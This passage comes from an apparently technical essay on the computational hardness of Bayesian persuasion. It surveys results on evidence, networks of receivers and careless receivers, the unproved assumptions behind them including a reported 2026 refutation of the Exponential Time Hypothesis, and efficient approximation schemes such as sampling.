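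In the paper's example, a product is good or bad with equal probability, and the buyer wants it only if she is at least 75 percent sure that it is good. With commitment, the seller could make a sale two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that he can always run one test, and that after each test there is a 50 percent chance that he can run another. A good product always passes his test, and a bad one passes a fifth of the time. He shows the buyer a pass if he gets one. If she knew he had run only one test, a pass would make her 83 percent sure. But she knows that he may have run several, and that a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so a pass makes her exactly 75 percent sure and she buys. He makes a sale two thirds of the time, as he would have with commitment.

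The construction requires that the sender can always run at least one test, that he can't fake a result, and that the receiver can respond to unexpected disclosures in a way the sender likes no better than the outcomes he is aiming for. Such a response always exists if the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state. If his ranking changes with the state, Arieli and Stewart prove that a suitable equilibrium exists but give no explicit construction, so a platform with such a ranking might still struggle to find a suitable equilibrium.

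### Receivers who see one another's messages

*Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) considers a supplier who sends reports to the managers of several companies. Each manager also sees the reports sent to her subordinates.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. One manager buys if she is at least 50 percent sure that it is good, two others need to be two thirds sure, and the supplier wants at least two purchases. If all reports are private, he always succeeds. He tells the first manager nothing, and she buys. He recommends the product to both of the others if it is good, and to one of them at random if it is bad, so a manager who hears a recommendation is two thirds sure that the product is good. His chances fall if managers also see the reports of those below them. If the three form a chain of command with the first manager at the top, he can succeed at most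 75 percent of the time. If she supervises the other two and they don't see each other's reports, the limit is 83 percent. These limits come from who sees which reports, so they would apply even to a supplier with unlimited computing power.

The supplier's problem can become computationally hard when each additional buyer is worth more to him the more buyers he already has. It is easy with private reports, but Zabarnyi proves that with chains of only three managers it has no FPTAS unless P = NP. An FPTAS is an approximation scheme whose running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Without one, getting very close to the optimum takes a lot of computation, but a rougher approximation may still be quick to compute. Zabarnyi gives an efficient method that achieves a fixed fraction of the optimum when chains of command are short. If the supplier cares only about how many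 managers buy, an efficient algorithm finds the exact optimum, as long as each company has an ordinary hierarchy. When some managers report to two supervisors, neither of whom oversees the other, even that simpler problem has no FPTAS. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion (2021)* had already shown that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard if the input may specify any arrangement of who sees which channel.

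The results are worse for the sender when people influence one another's opinions. *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games (2025)* considers a sender who wants people's opinions to end up within certain ranges. He can achieve at least 1/n of the optimum by building his scheme around the one person, out of n, who is most worth persuading. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially better fraction. Like the results on evidence, this strongly supports premise 2, but only in the worst case.

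### Cautious, careless and hard-to-reach receivers

Persuasion can also be computationally hard with a single receiver who departs from the standard model. Chen's cautious receiver, who might judge an action by its average payoff in the worst 10 percent of outcomes, adds little difficulty. With 50 states and 10 actions, the sender's linear program has at most 25,000 unknowns, instead of 500 in the standard model. Chen's NP-hardness proof uses a receiver whose attitude to risk has a separate piece for every clique in a network. It is hard to think of a customer like that, so the theorem is more about ways of writing down preferences than about caution.

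*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response (2024)* studies a more realistic problem, in which a careless receiver may take any action that is nearly as good as her best one. The sender may then need more than one recommendation per action. In an example with two actions and three states, a sender who uses only one per action gets at most half of what he could. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds the exact optimum in general, even though the input lists every state. The problem can be solved efficiently if there are few states or few actions, and a quasi-polynomial algorithm comes close to the optimum in every case.

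When the sender has fewer messages than the receiver has actions, guaranteeing any constant fraction of the sender's optimum is NP-hard in general, though tractable in some cases with independent actions, according to *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication (2020)*. Researchers have also proved that approximation is hard when the sender sends a public message to many receivers, as *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities (2024)* recounts, and when the sender doesn't know the receiver's preferences, as *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions (2021)* shows.

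The table lists the main theorems, all of which concern the worst case.

| Setting | What is hard | To what accuracy | Assumption | What the theorem does not exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent products that differ (Dughmi and Xu) | Computing the sender's best expected payoff | Exact | P ≠ NP is enough | Running the best scheme customer by customer; coming very close to it |
| Evidence, with commitment (*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*) | Finding a good scheme | Any fraction above roughly 1/n, for n states | P ≠ NP | An exact solution when the sender can stay silent |
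| Cheap talk (Babichenko and colleagues) | Finding the sender's best equilibrium | Within 1/113,792 of the payoff range | P ≠ NP | Slightly larger errors; exact solutions with few states, two actions or a sender whose payoff ignores the state |
| Chains of three managers whose purchases reinforce one another (Zabarnyi) | Approximating the sender's best payoff | Arbitrarily small error at polynomial cost | P ≠ NP | A fixed fraction of the optimum; an exact solution when only the number of buyers matters |
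| People who influence one another's opinions (*Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games*) | Finding a good scheme | Any fraction above roughly 1/n, for n people | P ≠ NP | A scheme built around one person, which earns 1/n |
| Cautious receiver with a compactly described attitude to risk (Chen) | Deciding whether the sender can reach a given payoff | Exact | P ≠ NP | An exact solution for a receiver who looks at her worst 10 percent of outcomes |
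| Careless receiver (*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*) | Finding the best scheme | Exact | P ≠ NP | A near-optimal scheme in quasi-polynomial time; an exact solution with few states or few actions |
| Fewer messages than actions (*Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*) | Finding a good scheme | Any constant fraction | P ≠ NP | A constant fraction in some cases with independent actions |

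## The unproved assumptions behind the hardness results

Every theorem in the table above needs only P ≠ NP. Several results about public signaling, where everyone sees the same message, need stronger conjectures, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most of these results concern elections or zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

| Assumption | What would refute it | Persuasion results that use it | Status in December 2026 |
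|---|---|---|---|
| Counting is hard (#P) | A polynomial-time algorithm that counts the solutions of a formula | Computing the exact value of the best scheme for products that differ | Open |
| P ≠ NP | A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT | The other results in the table above; getting arbitrarily close to the best public message in a zero-sum game at polynomial cost | Open |
| Planted cliques are hard to find | A polynomial-time algorithm that finds them in most random networks | Getting within a small constant of the best public message in a zero-sum game | Open |
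| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | An algorithm for 3-SAT faster than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 | Finding a nearly best public message for voters, or in a zero-sum game, in less than quasi-polynomial time | Refuted |

The first assumption is the safest, because counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and it might stay hard even if P = NP. The last two are riskier than P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would refute both.

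For zero-sum games and elections, quasi-polynomial algorithms find nearly optimal public messages. If that task were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which few theorists expect. In *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015) ruled out an FPTAS for signaling in zero-sum games by assuming P ≠ NP. To rule out a PTAS, they therefore relied on the riskier assumption that planted cliques are hard to find.

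A stronger result about traffic assumes only P ≠ NP. Bhaskar and colleagues consider an authority that makes public announcements about road conditions to reduce drivers' average travel time. When delays grow linearly with traffic, it is NP-hard to guarantee an average below 4/3 of the best achievable one. Full disclosure, which means telling drivers everything, already guarantees 4/3, so no efficient method can offer this sender a better guarantee.

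### Planted cliques and typical instances

In a network of n points where a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked, the largest clique (a set of points all linked to one another) has only about 2 log₂ n points. A larger clique can be planted by choosing k points at random and linking them all to one another. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find these k points, for some k well above (log n)² and well below √n.

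In a network of a million points, a typical point has 500,000 links, give or take 500. Belonging to a planted clique of 10,000 adds about 5,000 links, which is enough to identify the members, but belonging to one of 500 adds only about 250, which is too few to distinguish from random variation. The quasi-polynomial method instead tests every set of 40 points, since any clique that large would consist mainly of planted points. It would have to test about 10^192 sets.

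The 2026 paper *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n. It also lists broad families of methods for which researchers have evidence of failure, including a form of random local search.

Unlike NP-hardness, the planted clique conjecture rules out an efficient algorithm that fails only on a few contrived inputs, at least for these random networks. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) states a version for the easier task of detecting whether a network contains a planted clique. This version implies that if half the networks contain one, an efficient algorithm answers correctly at most two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

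Dughmi (2014), in *On the Hardness of Signaling*, built a persuasion problem from planted cliques. The state is a random point in a network. An attacker and a defender each name a point. The attacker gains 1 if his point is linked to the true one and incurs a penalty if the defender names the true point or the attacker's. The sender knows the true point and wants to help the attacker, but the defender hears everything the sender announces.

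A good announcement narrows the state down to a group of points that is densely linked, so that the attacker probably finds a link, and large, so that the defender probably guesses wrong. Large cliques are ideal. Dughmi plants enough of them to cover nearly the whole network, and the best scheme is then roughly to announce which clique contains the true point. Anyone with a nearly optimal scheme could use it to recover a constant fraction of the cliques. Dughmi proves that this is at least as hard as finding a single planted clique, so if finding one is hard, finding a nearly optimal scheme is hard too.

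If the conjecture is true, hard persuasion problems are typical within this family, which supports premise 3 better than an NP-hardness proof does. But Dughmi designed the family's networks for the proof, and nobody has shown that the problems platforms face resemble coin-toss networks with cliques hidden in them. The journal version, *On the hardness of designing public signals* (2019), draws the more modest conclusion that the best public messages probably have no simple description when there are several receivers.

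### Winning an election with one message

Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example with three voters. A politician holds position A, B or C with equal probability, and each voter likes a different one. Voting for him is worth 1 to a voter if he holds her position and −1 if he doesn't, while voting for his rival is worth −1/4. If he reveals nothing, each voter expects −1/3 from him and he gets no votes. If he reveals his position, he gets one. But if he truthfully names one of the two positions he does not hold, chosen at random, the voters who like the other two positions each think there is a 1/2 chance that he holds theirs. They expect 0 from him, which is better than −1/4, so he always wins two votes to one.

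In a large election, the sender has to find beliefs that satisfy enough voters at once. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, if ETH is true, this takes at least about N^(log N) steps for an election of size N, even if the sender settles for a bi-criteria guarantee. In their hard elections, either the sender can win with certainty while every voter obeys exactly, or he can't win at all, even if voters overlook a small loss. An algorithm that guaranteed any positive fraction of the optimum would distinguish the two cases.

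The proof assumes that voters overlook a loss of less than 1/12,000 of the payoff range, so the theorem doesn't exclude a fast algorithm for voters who overlook a loss of 1 percent. If voters overlook no loss at all, P ≠ NP alone is enough to rule out a PTAS.

Castiglioni and colleagues also give an algorithm that roughly matches their lower bound, provided the sender can efficiently compute his payoff from any given beliefs. It uses random samples of states to approximate complicated beliefs. The sender considers only beliefs that correspond to samples of a fixed size, and a linear program finds the best combination of them. The method is not practical as it stands, because with 100 voters, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 10 percent loss of payoff, the proof uses samples with tens of thousands of entries.

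### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both results come with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The exponent of the running time is roughly n·log log n/√(log n). Because log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c above zero, contradicting ETH.

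"Eventually" means at sizes that no computer will ever handle, far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, notes that both companies' papers say their algorithms are not meant to be run. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's version overtakes the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only beyond 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, and lowers this to 2^(8.6 billion) with improvements. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every setting on formulas with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

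The refutation removes the premise of the lower bound for elections and of a similar bound for zero-sum games in Rubinstein's *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard, and lying is even harder* (2015). The planted clique result for zero-sum games still stands, because nobody knows how to derive either conjecture from the other.

The new 3-SAT algorithm does not imply a faster algorithm for persuasion. Computational Complexity points out that a consequence of ETH can be true even though ETH is false. The new algorithm also doesn't improve on existing methods for problems such as planning the shortest tour, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A sender would face the same obstacle. He would have to translate his election into a formula, which is the reverse of the translation in the hardness proof. If that formula had about N variables, solving it would take far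 longer than using the quasi-polynomial method he already has.

### What remains of the lower bound

How much of the bound can be rescued depends on how large an election the proof builds from a formula. Let n be the number of variables plus the number of clauses. Castiglioni and colleagues first rewrite the formula so that either some setting satisfies every clause or every setting violates at least a fixed fraction of them. They then divide the variables and the clauses into roughly √n groups each, with roughly √n members per group. The election has a separate state for every possible setting of the variables that appear in a group of clauses. Since √n variables have 2^√n settings, the size of the election is

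$$N = 2^{\tilde{O}(\sqrt{n})}$$

where the tilde means that the exponent omits logarithmic factors. These elections are enormous. A formula with 100 variables and clauses in total, which is easy to solve, becomes an election with more than 2^100 voters in the published construction. The theorem is about growth rates, and its own instances don't resemble any real electorate.

Leaving out the logarithmic factors, n is about (log N)². Now replace ETH with the weaker hypothesis that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1. A fast algorithm for elections would yield a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, so elections need at least about

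$$2^{n^{c}} \approx 2^{(\log N)^{2c}} = N^{(\log N)^{2c-1}}$$

steps. With c = 3/4, this is N^√(log N), which still grows faster than any polynomial. With c = 1/2, it is only about N, and with a smaller c the bound is lower than the time it takes to read the input. The hypothesis therefore excludes a polynomial-time algorithm exactly when c is greater than 1/2. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't refute any c below 1, because for large n its exponent is greater than n^c for every such c.

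Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to a hypothesis from 1990, which amounts to assuming the bound for every c below 1. They prove that the hypothesis is the same whether n counts variables alone or variables plus clauses, and that many lower bounds based on ETH survive with slightly smaller exponents. Their theorem also covers translations as slow as the one from formulas to elections, for which it gives a lower bound of N^((log N)^(1−ε)) for every ε above zero, nearly the original bound.

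The original bound might even hold unchanged, since it already ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent. It would follow if 3-SAT needs 2^(n/(log n)^b) steps for some constant b. Brunner and colleagues discuss a closely related family of hypotheses, which the new algorithms refute for b below 1/2 and leave open for larger b and for b equal to 1/2.

Researchers in other fields have already made this kind of repair. Manurangsi's *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016, revised in 2026) concerns choosing k points in a network with as many links among them as possible. The revised version replaces ETH with the hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues favour, and proves a slightly weaker limit on approximation.

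Replacing the assumption with a more cautious one would not be enough to prove the lower bound for elections. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), suggests assuming only that some c between 0 and 1 exists for which 3-SAT has no algorithm running in 2^(n^c) steps. If this held only for c up to 0.4, his hypothesis would be correct, but the lower bound for elections would not follow from it.

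Gasarch also gives a reason to trust P ≠ NP more than the other conjectures. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would provide one for every problem in NP, and he finds this more persuasive than the many failed attempts to find such an algorithm. ETH had no comparable support. Neither did two conjectures about how fast an algorithm can find three numbers that add up to zero or find shortest paths, and Anthropic refuted both in the same month. The evidence for the planted clique conjecture also consists largely of failed attempts, together with proofs that particular kinds of algorithm don't work. Premise 2 is therefore better supported for senders who must show real evidence, or whose receivers influence one another's opinions, than for senders of public messages whose receivers tolerate small losses.

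## How close to the optimum a sender can get cheaply

The hardness theorem for a shop with differing products concerns only the exact value of its best scheme, whereas premise 2 is about sellers who would settle for slightly less. Dughmi and Xu give three efficient methods for a single receiver. The first finds the exact optimum when the products are identical. The second, which is simpler, labels each product separately and achieves at least 63 percent of the optimum. The third works for any products and comes within any chosen error of the optimum, provided the receiver ignores an equally small loss.

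### Products that look alike

When all the products have the same list of types, at least one optimal scheme treats them alike. Two lists of probabilities describe such a scheme, one for the type of the recommended product and one for the type of any other product. The adviser whose stocks are of a low, moderate or high type needs six numbers, whether he has two stocks or forty.

A linear program searches for the best six numbers. It requires the recommended stock to be worth at least as much to the investor as any other, and it requires that some rule could produce the numbers, a condition that Border's theorem characterizes. With two stocks, at least one is moderate 5/9 of the time, so no rule can recommend a moderate stock more often than that. The adviser would like to recommend each stock whenever it is moderate, which would mean recommending a moderate stock two thirds of the time,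 but he can recommend only one when both are moderate. A fast procedure detects impossible demands like this, and the solver uses them to narrow its search until it reaches 5/9. When an investor arrives, the adviser shuffles the stocks, looks at their types and runs a lottery with the probabilities he has computed.

*Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* describes the best scheme more intuitively. The seller gives each product a score equal to the seller's payoff plus w times the buyer's payoff, and recommends the product with the highest score. The weight w is the same in every state. Since the products look alike to the buyer beforehand, she follows the recommendation as long as the scheme earns her at least as much as choosing blindly would. The seller therefore uses the smallest w that achieves this and breaks ties with a suitable lottery. The products don't have to be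 independent, as long as the buyer can't tell them apart in advance, like a traveller comparing hotels she has never heard of. For several common kinds of such problems, an efficient algorithm finds the right weight.

### Labelling each product separately

Dughmi and Xu's simpler scheme gives some products a star (they call it the signal HIGH). It starts from the same linear program but leaves out Border's condition, so the solution's payoff to the seller may be higher than any real scheme can achieve. The solution gives, for each type, the probability that a product of that type gets a star. The seller stars each product independently with the probability for its type. On average, one of the n products gets a star. He recommends a starred product if there is one, and otherwise any product.

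The stars are independent, so a star on one product tells the buyer nothing about the others, and the linear program ensures that a starred product is worth at least as much to her as an unstarred one. She therefore obeys exactly. Whenever there is a star, the seller earns on average what the linear program promised, which is at least the true optimum. With n products, the probability that there is no star at all is

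$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n \le \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

so the seller gets at least a share 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the optimum, as long as his payoffs are never negative.

With two stocks, the linear program's solution is to star every moderate stock and a quarter of the others, so each stock has a star half the time. A starred stock is moderate with probability 2/3 and low or high with probability 1/6 each, so its expected return is slightly more than 1. An unstarred stock is equally likely to be low or high, so its expected return is exactly 1, and the investor follows the star. At least one of the two stocks has a star three quarters of the time, so the adviser succeeds with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. That is 90 percent of the optimum of 5/9. Silence and full disclosure each give him 1/3, so he gets three quarters of the possible gain over either.

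The guarantee was also 1/2, or three quarters of the linear program's value of 2/3. No scheme can achieve 2/3, so the seller does better relative to the best possible than the guarantee suggests. The gap between the linear program's value and what is achievable can be larger. Suppose each of n products is good for both parties with probability 1/n and otherwise worthless to both. The seller then stars exactly the good products, which is the best anyone could do, but the proof guarantees him only about 63 percent of the linear program's value.

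In other cases the simple scheme really is worse. With 20 stocks, the adviser stars only 15 percent of the moderate ones, because he can star only one stock on average. About 36 percent of the time no stock has a star, and he has to recommend an unstarred one, which is moderate with probability 0.30. He therefore succeeds about 75 percent of the time. Recommending any moderate stock would almost never fail, so a sender who understands his own problem may not need a general method.

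Because the coin tosses are separate, 20 colluding senders who each see one stock could run this scheme without sharing what they see. Dughmi and Xu left open whether a similar scheme works when the products differ. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* gives a partial answer for a buyer who has a reliable fallback, such as a familiar brand, that is as good for her as any other product is on average. The seller ranks the products by how much he earns per recommendation and looks at them one at a time. For each, he tosses a coin whose bias depends on the type he sees, and he recommends the first product whose coin comes up heads. If none does, he recommends the fallback. The buyer has no incentive to ignore the recommendation, and with many products the seller gets roughly 63 percent of the optimum, which is #P-hard to find exactly for differing products in general.

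### Solving a sample of the problem

The third method needs neither identical nor independent products. It requires only that the sender can draw random states from the prior. When a receiver arrives, he does the following:

1. He observes the true state.
2. He draws K − 1 other states at random and puts the true one in a random place among them.
3. He solves the ordinary linear program for persuasion as if these K states were the only ones and all equally likely, except that each recommendation may be up to ε worse for the receiver than her best alternative.
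4. He sends the recommendation that the solution gives for the true state.

The sender never works out a complete scheme. The receiver loses at most ε by following his recommendation. Suppose she saw the list of K states without being told which was real. Each would be equally likely, because the true state is itself a random draw and its place in the list is random. The linear program ensures that, averaged over the list, she loses at most ε by following the recommendation. This holds for every possible list, so it also holds when she doesn't see the list.

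The sender's payoff falls short of the optimum only if a random list supports less persuasion than the full prior does. The difficulty is with recommendations that the best scheme makes very rarely, because a list contains too few examples of them to tell whether they are obedient. In their proof, Dughmi and Xu replace these with honest recommendations, which name the receiver's best action in the actual state and are therefore obedient on any list. Replacing every recommendation that has a probability below ε/4n affects less than ε/4 of cases in total, which lowers the sender's expected payoff by at most ε/2 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The remaining recommendations are common enough for a large sample to represent them well.

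The guarantee is bi-criteria, with a loss of at most ε in payoff and at most ε in obedience. For n actions, the proof uses a sample of

$$K=\left\lceil \frac{256\,n^2}{\varepsilon^4}\,\ln\frac{4n}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

states. This does not depend on how many states there are in total, which is what makes the method efficient in the theoretical sense. With 20 products and ε = 0.1, however, K is about 6.8 billion, and the seller would be better off solving the full problem, since 20 products of three types have only 3.5 billion states. With 40 products, K is about 30 billion, compared with more than 10^19 states. A smaller sample may work just as well, since the formula only gives a size that is certainly sufficient. As a refutation of premise 2 the theorem is complete, but a shop could not use the method with the sample sizes in the proof.

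### What a sample cannot reveal

Dughmi and Xu prove that a sender who knows the prior only through samples must allow the receiver a small loss.

Suppose a town council wants commuters to walk. On a rainy day, walking is worth 0.99 to a commuter and driving is worth 1. On a sunny day, walking is worth 1 and driving is worth 0. In a town where it always rains, a commuter who follows advice only when it benefits them never walks. In a town where about 2 percent of days are sunny, the council can recommend walking every day and commuters will obey, because their gain on the sunny days outweighs their small losses on the rainy ones.

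Ten past weather reports will all show rain in the first town, and will do so 82 percent of the time in the second. If the council sees only rain, recommending walking would be slightly bad advice in the first town, but not recommending it would lose most of the possible walkers in the second. About a hundred reports would be enough to tell these towns apart, but a hundred is too few if the inconvenience of rain and the share of sunny days are both made even smaller. No fixed sample size is enough for a method that must always be fully obedient and achieve even a small constant share of the optimum. If the commuters overlook a loss of 0.01, the council can recommend walking in both towns.

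More computing power would not help the council. The example has two states and two actions, so a council that knew how often the sun shone would only have to solve a linear program with four unknowns. The limit comes entirely from missing information, so it does not support the claim that computational hardness protects receivers. Similarly, Dughmi and Xu prove that no fixed number of samples is always enough for a sender who insists on exactly the optimal payoff, even if receivers overlook any loss below 1/4. In their example the best possible payoff is tiny, so the limit does not affect a sender who accepts a small additive loss.

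### Advice that is slightly worse than it should be

The sampling method works as promised only if receivers follow a recommendation even when an alternative is slightly better for them. They may not notice the difference. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, cite evidence that people often fail to apply Bayes' rule correctly, and calculate how much such errors can reduce a receiver's payoff. If her probability for every event is within one percentage point of the correct one, she loses at most 2 percent of the payoff range. But errors of this size may also lead her to reject advice that is slightly better for her than the alternatives.

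*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* illustrates how a small error about the buyer can ruin a seller's scheme. A third of the seller's apples are good. A good apple is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one −1. The seller labels all the good apples and 49.9 percent of the bad ones "probably good", and sells two thirds of his stock. But if the buyer believes that only 32 percent of the apples are good, or values a good one at 0.98, she buys nothing.

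The seller can protect himself while losing few sales. If he calls only 45 percent of the bad apples "probably good", the buyer still purchases despite either error, and he sells 63 percent of his apples. Chen and Lin prove that this works generally, as long as every action is the receiver's only best choice in some state. A small change to the best scheme then gives her a clear reason to obey, and the sender gets nearly his optimal payoff even if she always picks whichever nearly best action suits him least. The condition matters because, if an action is never better for the receiver than the alternative, she will take it only when she is indifferent, and no change to the scheme can give her a reason to prefer it.

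An adviser with two stocks can get the protection without lowering his chance of success. His best scheme picks a stock at random when neither is moderate, which leaves the investor almost indifferent about following his recommendation. If he instead recommends the high stock whenever the other is low, he still succeeds 5/9 of the time, but the recommended stock now returns about 11/9 on average and the other about 7/9.

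The same idea can turn a nearly obedient scheme into a fully obedient one. Suppose the prosecutor says "guilty" for 60 percent of innocent defendants, which is slightly too many for a judge who overlooks no loss. He can instead use this scheme in a random five sixths of cases and tell the truth in the rest, without revealing which are which. He then calls only half of the innocent defendants guilty, so the judge is just willing to convict. The prosecutor wins convictions in two thirds of cases, which is the optimum.

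The sender has to add more truth when an action is less often the receiver's best. Suppose each of n products is best for the buyer with probability 1/n and, when it is, beats any given alternative by g on average. If a scheme leaves her at most ε worse off, then telling the truth in a share nε/g of cases makes it fully obedient. With 20 products, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, that share is 4 percent. Combined with the sampling method, this gives a fully obedient and nearly optimal scheme in polynomial time, although such a small ε requires an astronomically large sample. This is consistent with the example of the two towns, because the council there doesn't know whether walking is the best choice on a few days or on none.

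Chen and Lin also prove that, under the same condition, a sender can achieve only a little more with a receiver whose small mistakes all favour him than with a perfectly rational one. He therefore can't use the tolerance in a bi-criteria guarantee to gain much beyond the ordinary optimum. The exception is a receiver who learns by trial and error how to respond to the sender. The sender can always do almost as well against such a receiver as against a rational one, and in one of Chen and Lin's examples he does much better.

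### When recommendations are the wrong kind of message

With a careless receiver, a sender who uses only one recommendation per action can lose half of what he could get. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* gives an example in which both parties want the receiver's action to match the state. Two of the three states each have a matching action, and the third, which is very rare, has none. The receiver is so careless that she may do anything unless she is certain of the best action. With three messages, the sender can reveal the state and nearly always get a match. With only two, one per action, he has to use the same message for the rare state and one of the common ones, so about half of the time she is uncertain and may take the wrong action.

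Her tolerance in this example is the entire payoff range, so the example doesn't show that recommendations fail for a receiver who overlooks a loss of 1 percent. But it does show why the sender's linear program has to change. Each message must now correspond to a set of actions the receiver might take and the one that is best for her. With n actions there can be n·2^(n−1) such messages, which is 5,120 for ten actions and more than ten million for 20. If there are few states, most of these messages are impossible, and an efficient search finds the possible ones.

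The proof that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard works for any fixed tolerance below the full payoff range, but here too the sender can come very close to the optimum without finding it. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether n whole numbers that add up to zero can be split into two groups of equal size that each add up to zero. The sender has one state for each number, and he gets the highest possible payoff of 1/2 only if he finds such a split. If he splits the numbers into two equal-sized groups at random and announces which group contains the true state, he still gets at least 1/2 − 1/(4n) for large n. With 100 numbers, he loses at most 0.25% of the payoff range.

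Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, replace the worst-case receiver with one who sometimes chooses the worse action, with a probability that falls smoothly as her expected loss from it grows. If her two actions are buying and not buying, a sender who uses only the messages "buy" and "don't buy" can fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of states. When he puts all the bad products under one message, a slightly bad product looks as bad as the group's average, so she is less likely to buy it by mistake than if he had described it accurately.

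Feng and colleagues prove that if the sender earns the same from every sale, some scheme of a simple kind they call censorship is optimal. The sender groups the good products, and perhaps some mediocre ones, under a single message and fully discloses each of the others. If he doesn't know how error-prone the buyer is, he can use the best censorship scheme for a perfectly rational buyer and still get at least half of the optimum. But when his payoff depends on the state, no scheme guarantees a fixed fraction of the optimum for every level of error. Even a sender with unlimited computing power would face this limit, because it comes from not knowing how error-prone the buyer is.

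### Premise 2 for one receiver

Premise 2 is false for a sender who can commit to a scheme, is free to say nothing, and faces one receiver with no other source of information. The sampling method disproves it for receivers who tolerate small losses. Sometimes telling the truth extends the result to receivers who tolerate none, provided each action is clearly their best choice reasonably often. The sampling method is too slow to be a practical concern as it stands. Scores and stars are much faster, and a shop could use them on 40 products in an instant, but their guarantees cover only products that look alike beforehand or, in the version with coin tosses in sequence, buyers with a reliable fallback. If a shop outside these conditions does badly with such simple rules, the computational complexity of near-optimal persuasion is not the reason.

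Premise 2 holds in the worst case when a sender must show real evidence and can't stay silent. With many receivers, even getting within a small error of the optimum can be computationally intractable, as Zabarnyi shows for chains of three managers. Premise 2 may also hold for a single receiver who has her own sources. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study a platform whose customers consult a review site before deciding whether to buy. The platform sees whether each customer buys, but not what the reviews say. It can still learn how informative the reviews are by varying its own messages, and the number of customers it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and possible reviews. Halving its average loss per customer takes about 16 times as many customers.

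The slow part is turning what the platform has learned into a scheme, which takes exponential time with Vurankaya and Topcu's method. For each of its own messages, the platform has to decide which reviews should still lead to a sale. With 10 possible reviews, there are at most 1,024 sets of reviews to consider, but with 40 reviews and many states there can be about a trillion. This doesn't rule out a faster method, but Vurankaya and Topcu point out that a platform that already knows how informative the reviews are faces the same problem as a sender responding to a rival's scheme. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* proved that this problem is NP-hard in general, even with very small errors allowed. A customer who reads independent reviews may therefore make the platform's problem harder, as well as being better informed.

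## How a platform's data and private channels make the problem easier

Many hardness theorems concern a sender who must address everyone with one message, or who doesn't know what the receiver wants. A large platform is rarely in either position. It shows each user a personalized page and records what she clicks and buys. Premise 3, that real platforms face hard problems, depends on how much these advantages help.

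### One prosecutor and three judges

Suppose the prosecutor faces three judges. Two votes are enough to convict, and each judge wants her own vote to be correct. As before, 100 of the 300 defendants are guilty. If the judges all hear the same message, they all vote the same way, and the prosecutor gets at most 200 convictions, the same maximum as with one judge.

With private messages he can get 250 convictions. He tells all three judges "guilty" for every guilty defendant. Each judge will still follow a "guilty" message if she also hears it for up to 100 innocent defendants, so he can send 300 false messages in total. Each wrongful conviction takes only two false messages, so he picks 150 innocent defendants at random, and for each he says "guilty" to two randomly chosen judges and "innocent" to the third. A public message would reach all three judges, so each wrongful conviction would use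 up three false messages.

The advantage of private messages can grow with the size of the audience. Xu, in slides for *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, describes an adviser who wants his student to win at least one of two fellowships. A third of his students are excellent, and each programme accepts a student who is at least as likely to be excellent as not. If both programmes read the same letter, he succeeds two thirds of the time. With separate letters, he can praise excellent students to both programmes and average ones to a single programme chosen at random. Half the students praised to each programme are then excellent, so the programme accepts them, and every student wins a fellowship. In a version with nine programmes, private letters succeed at least five times as often as public ones.

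### Why separate messages are easier to compute

In the paper itself, Dughmi and Xu (2016) consider receivers who each say yes or no and don't care what the others do. The sender wants as many as possible to say yes. Let φ(S | θ) be the probability that he recommends "yes" to exactly the receivers in the set S, and let uᵢ(θ) be what receiver i gains by saying yes in state θ. The linear programs for private and public messages differ only in their obedience constraints:

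$$\text{private:}\quad \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\Bigl[\sum_{S\ni i}\varphi(S\mid\theta)\Bigr]u_i(\theta)\ \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } i$$

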